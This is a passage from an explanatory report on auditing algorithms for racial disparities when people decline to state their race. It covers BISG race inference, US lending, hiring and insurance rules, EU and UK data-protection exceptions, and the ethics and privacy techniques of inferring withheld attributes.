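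Readers can also calculate the bounds from the row. If every error in the unlabelled cases involved a non-white patient and every correct result involved a white patient, the non-white error rate would be 70 points higher than the white rate. With the opposite assignment, it would be 37 points lower. Neither extreme is plausible, but the labelled cases alone don't show how much the gap in error rates depends on the missing labels.

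Selvaraj and colleagues used an "Unknown" category when they adjusted other comparisons for race. The difference in error rates between women and men, adjusted for race and clinical guideline, had an interval from −0.7 to +1.7 points. When they dropped the cases of unknown race, the interval widened to −3.3 to +3.9. The first interval is narrower because it uses far more cases, but race was unknown in most of them, so the model could not adjust for it. An "Unknown" category keeps people in the analysis but does not separate the racial groups within it.

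The total error rate can also hide a disparity. Selvaraj and colleagues count two kinds of error: approving a case that a human reviewer would have escalated, which lets treatment go ahead, and escalating a case that a reviewer would have approved, which can delay it. If white patients mostly got mistaken approvals and non-white patients mostly got unnecessary escalations, their total error rates could be equal. Anterior's system made 230 errors of the first kind and 203 of the second, so the company could report each kind separately for white patients, non-white patients and patients of unknown race. The non-white figures would rest on only about 11 errors, however.

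## What law and consent allow after someone declines

US lenders generally must ask mortgage applicants about their race but generally may not ask car loan applicants. Rules on estimating race from names also vary. New York City doesn't allow such estimates in the audits it requires of hiring tools, while Colorado has proposed requiring life insurers to make them.

### When US lenders may ask about race

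Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include collecting data that another law or a regulator requires, and collecting data for a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance.

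A lender that asks applicants their race for a self-test must tell them that they don't have to answer, that it wants the information to monitor its compliance, and that it may not hold their answer or their refusal against them. It must also tell them if it will fill in missing answers from their appearance or surname. A car lender that makes these disclosures first can therefore legally ask customers their race for a self-test, and even guess the race of those who refuse.

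A self-test also has a legal advantage over BISG. If the lender corrects any likely violations, Regulation B shields the results from regulators and from applicants who sue. The protection covers only tests that create new information, not statistical analyses of existing loan files. A BISG analysis of names and addresses already on file probably wouldn't qualify, so a lender that avoids asking its customers may take on more legal risk.

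By contrast, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires mortgage lenders to ask anyone who applies to buy or refinance a main home about race and certain other sensitive attributes, though the applicant doesn't have to answer. The CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, which has the instructions for reporting mortgage data, covers what happens after a refusal.

| How the applicant declines | What the lender does |
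|---|---|
| In person or on a video call | Records race from appearance or surname |
| Ticks the refusal box by post or online, or refuses by phone | Reports that the applicant did not provide the information |
| Leaves the question blank by post or online, then meets the lender to complete the application | Asks again, and records race from appearance or surname if the applicant still doesn't answer |

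When a lender labels an applicant's race or ethnicity from appearance or surname, it has to flag the label and may use only broad categories such as Asian or Hispanic. The flag lets auditors separate these labels from self-reports, which is worth doing because a loan officer's guess measures perceived race. Some answers recorded as self-reports also come from someone else, because a co-applicant may answer for an absent partner.

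Lenders are allowed to put the questions on a separate form, but this may reduce the number of answers they get. In a mail survey by Ziegenfuss and colleagues, using a separate sheet led far more people to withhold their race. According to the CFPB, possible causes of high non-reporting include deliberate misreporting and application screens that discourage answers. The CFPB has also penalized lenders for bad data. Freedom Mortgage, one of the largest in the US, had to pay $3.95 million for submitting false information.

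### The Ally case

Car lenders' files don't record borrowers' race, so regulators lack that data too. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG to estimate borrowers' race in a case against Ally, which bought car loans from dealers and let them add to the interest rate. The agencies concluded that about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid mark-ups that were on average 0.20 to 0.29 percentage points higher than those white borrowers paid. Ally settled for $98 million, including $80 million in compensation for borrowers. Similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

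Lenders disputed BISG's accuracy. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade group, Baines and Courchane tested it on mortgages and found that it overstated racial disparities. In 2015, Republican staff of a House committee called the CFPB's work "junk science", and in 2018 Congress revoked the agency's guidance on car lending. Dong and Wang describe the accusation that the statistics were invalid as a political weapon for people who wanted to limit the agency's powers.

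Even if the critics had political motives, they may have been right about the statistics. Xin and colleagues cite another mortgage study, Zhang (2018), that also found overstatement. But they cite two others that found understatement, one of them only for some ways of using the probabilities.

In the neighbourhood example, the same probabilities can make the estimated gap too small or too large. The true gap is 20 points, but the weighted estimator gives 12.5 and a regression that compares North with South gives 50. Both analyses use the correct probabilities for each neighbourhood, so arguing about how often BISG labels individuals correctly would miss the main problem.

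Nobody can measure the error for Ally's own borrowers, because nobody recorded their race. An agency can estimate that Black borrowers as a group overpaid without labelling any individual, but paying out the settlement meant deciding which borrowers would get a cheque.

### Federal policy since 2025

The Ally case relied on disparate impact, the legal term for when a policy applies the same rules to everyone but harms one group more. Bias audits of AI systems often look for disparate impact too, since few models use race directly. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

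A year later the CFPB removed the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977. The agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The agency now holds, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

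Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes on October 29, 2026, in the second such lawsuit.

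Under the new rule, deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and lenders still may not ask car-loan applicants about race. The rule mainly changes incentives, by giving lenders less reason to look for disparities they didn't intend, but also less to fear from federal regulators if they find one. Company lawyers told Andrus and colleagues that this fear was one reason for not collecting the data, so the net effect on voluntary audits is hard to predict.

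Mortgage lenders must still collect data on applicants' race. In January 2026 a nonprofit law firm petitioned the CFPB to end the requirement, arguing that the data expose applicants to discrimination by governments and companies (Orrick, 2026). The next month the CFPB (2026) gave notice that it sought to extend the existing collection.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has cut back its plans for collecting data on small-business loans. Lenders will have to collect the race of business owners, but not the loan's price or the reason for a denial, so auditors won't be able to use these records to check whether one group pays more. Lenders have until January 1, 2028, to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

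### Hiring tools and insurance

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools each year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. City guidance from 2023 doesn't allow auditors to infer anyone's race or sex. Auditors leave people of unknown race out of the calculation and report how many they left out.

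If the 10,000 applicants were seeking jobs instead of loans, the audit would report 1,600 unknowns and a ratio of 50% / 80% = 0.63 for group B, when the true ratio is 60% / 80% = 0.75. This respects the applicants' refusal, but the official result then has the bias of complete-case analysis.

Insurance regulators have taken the opposite approach. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms. In 2023 its insurance regulator drafted an annual test for life insurers, which Xin and colleagues still described as a draft in 2026.

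1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG.
2. It runs regressions of approvals and premiums on the inferred race, adjusting for policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a disparity is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, the insurer tests which data inputs contribute to it.

Because of the threshold, errors in BIFSG labels can change whether an investigation happens. Suppose the limit for premiums were 5%. In the North Carolina car insurance data, BIFSG labels overstated the Black-white gap by 29%, which would turn a true difference of 4% into 5.2% and trigger an investigation. If the labels instead shrank the gap by a third, as mixing alone would have done in that data, a true difference of 7% would appear as 4.7% and fall below the limit. Xin and colleagues advise treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure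 of discrimination.

In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose among inference methods and control variables. The regression would also adjust for the model's own output. If an insurer follows its model exactly, applicants with the same model output get the same decision, so the test will find no disparity however badly the model treats one group.

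New York State's insurance regulator gives insurers more discretion than the Colorado draft does. In Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024, it encourages them to test for disparities but doesn't expect them to collect more data on race. They may use the data they have or infer group membership with accepted statistical methods. An insurer in New York City could therefore estimate race when auditing its premiums, but not in the required audit of its hiring tool.

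### Europe's exception for detecting bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not on the list, which helps explain why the practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed usually had data on them but not on race. A company can't avoid these rules simply by inferring an attribute instead of asking for it. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as sensitive.

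Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a doubtful one in hiring. He and colleagues cite arguments that job seekers can't consent freely because the employer has so much power over them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore added another route. Under Article 10(5), providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools, could use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to:

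- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough
- limit re-use and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy protection
- control who could see the data, and keep other parties out
- delete the data after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ended
- record why it needed the data

The EU has since widened this exception. Its Digital Omnibus on AI was published on July 24, 2026, and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The exception is now in a new Article 4a. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary written before the final vote, describes extending it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of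 high-risk systems must still meet all the safeguards, including the test that other data would not be enough.

In January 2026, data protection authorities supported the aim of the reform but warned that it must not weaken people's right to data protection, according to an article on Mondaq. The Omnibus postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many companies can therefore already use sensitive data to check for bias, although they are not yet required to check for it.

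The necessity test could rule out some of the methods that US companies use. If a company can measure a disparity by persuading a random sample of 400 people to state their ethnicity, it will struggle to show that estimating the ethnicity of millions is strictly necessary. Some countries, such as France, also don't collect the racial statistics that BISG requires. Dong and Wang cite researchers there who used parents' country of origin instead.

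Unlike the US and EU rules described here, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organizations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality without asking for consent, but anyone can make them stop using their own data by giving written notice. Organizations can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, considered inferring attributes as a possible solution where companies can't feasibly ask for them.

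### Is it acceptable to infer race after a refusal?

In interviews that Andrus and colleagues published in 2021, companies generally disapproved of inferring race. Some had tried it but rarely put it into use. One legal adviser worried that privacy laws might force companies to show people their inferred attributes, and wondered whether users knew that companies might be making such guesses. A few companies had instead collected data on race in small studies, with informed consent, payment and legal review. LinkedIn and Meta have since built inference into large systems, but the objections remain.

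Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, set out many of those objections. People can refuse when a company asks for their race, but they have no say when it infers their race instead, and they may never find out. Those who do can react angrily, as Facebook users did when they learned that it had been assigning them an "ethnic affinity". Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law prohibits asking for the attribute but does not prohibit using it to look for discrimination, which pushes companies towards inferring it, despite some of the greatest risks to privacy and accuracy.

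When someone declines to state an attribute, how seriously inferring it overrides their choice depends on what they were refusing. Some people leave a question blank because the form is long. Others don't want a loan officer to know their race when deciding on their application, and a calculation the officer never sees respects that wish. Others don't want anyone to classify them, and only leaving them out of the calculation would satisfy them. Companies could at least record refusals separately from skipped questions, as the mortgage rules do.

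Inference also misclassifies people. The weighted estimator doesn't label anyone Black or white, but its errors can still harm a group. If a company used a flawed estimate to declare its system fair, the people harmed by the system would be worse off than if the company had admitted it didn't know whether the system was fair.

Misuse is probably the most serious risk. Andrus and Villeneuve note that governments can use demographic data to detain and deport people, and that country of birth, language and contact lists can reveal immigration status even if nobody collected that status directly. The petition against mortgage data collection makes a similar argument about discrimination, though the petitioners want to end a practice that civil-rights groups have long supported.

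One argument for inferring race is that harm continues when nobody measures it. Andrus and Villeneuve, who don't argue that companies should never use such data, give the example of COVID-19. US state and local records often left out race, which hid the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until data collection and inference improved. Removing race from a decision doesn't prevent disparities, because a model can produce the same disparity from other information.

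One person's refusal also affects other people. In the 10,000-applicant example, refusals by 800 members of group B raised the measured gap from 20 points to 30. The opposite pattern of refusal would have made the gap look smaller than it was. People have every right to keep their race private, but it is less obvious that they have a right to stop a company from estimating how it treats 2,000 people.

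Dong and Wang, writing about gender, compare an illegitimate prediction to an infringement of a right, which can be permissible if a specific purpose justifies it and it goes no further than that purpose requires. They don't consider measuring a disparity a sufficient purpose by itself, since a valid measurement that leads to no awareness or action may benefit nobody. A company that wants to infer race after someone declines to state it should therefore be able to say what it would change if it found a gap.

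By that standard, US mortgage law is harder to defend than a well-run BISG audit. A loan officer who records the race of someone who declined to state it puts a label on that person's file, whereas an audit needs only totals. The mortgage rule does have one ethical advantage, since it requires the lender to tell the applicant about this practice.

### Opt-outs, deletion and divided data

A company can give people a separate way to opt out of inference. If few people use it, the estimate of the gap loses little precision. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 decliners opted out, spread evenly across groups and decisions, and a follow-up survey revealed everyone else's group. The bounds on the gap would be 17.8 to 22.0 points. If all 1,600 opted out, the bounds would widen back to 0.8 to 44.5 points. The company can still count how many of the people who opted out were approved, since that doesn't require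 knowing their race, and it should publish the number.

Deleting the estimates after adding up the totals prevents staff from stumbling on them and hackers from stealing them. It doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who still has the names and addresses can recreate the estimates in minutes. Deletion also means an outside auditor can't recheck the calculation later, and the company can't identify the people it owes compensation.

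Dividing the data between organizations gives stronger protection. In the scheme that He and colleagues describe, a trusted third party takes a job applicant's attribute, x, and a random number, r, and creates two shares:

x + r and x − r.

The hiring company gets one share and the third party keeps the other. Suppose x is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. If the random number r is 37 for a member of group B, the shares are x + r = 38 and x − r = −36. The company can't tell the applicant's group from the 38, because a member of group A with an r of 38 would have the same share. But if each organization adds up its own shares and they halve the combined total, the random numbers cancel and they get the number of people in group B. Doing this separately for successful and rejected applicants lets them calculate the disparity.

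The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used similar calculations to measure wage gaps without employers revealing their pay data. The method also works with race probabilities, and LinkedIn does something similar with encryption. However, the third party sees the attribute when it creates the shares, so the applicant has to trust it not to keep a record. Creating the shares on the applicant's phone would avoid this.

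Totals can also reveal a person's group, for example when a company rejected only one applicant. Adding random noise to the totals helps prevent this, and it reduces accuracy much less than randomizing each answer. In a study by Zaccour and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, fairness measures remained reliable with 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5. Randomized response needs far more people at a similar ε.

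These techniques keep an attribute secret, but they don't give people a say in how it is used. Purpose limits do more to address that, especially when they are law, as in the EU and the UK. A company's own promise is weaker because the company can change it. BISG came from research on health disparities, but Dong and Wang note that advertisers could use it to target individuals. Andrus and Villeneuve also consider giving affected communities a role in governing the data, which would make it harder for a company to change the purpose on its own.

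Inferring sexual orientation or disability poses a much greater privacy risk. Names and addresses are almost useless for guessing either, so a company would have to use purchases, browsing or private messages. Errors could make the audit misleading, and a correct inference could expose someone to an employer, an insurer or their family. If someone declines to state one of these attributes, the company can offer a more private way to answer, but it has no good reason to try to infer the attribute.
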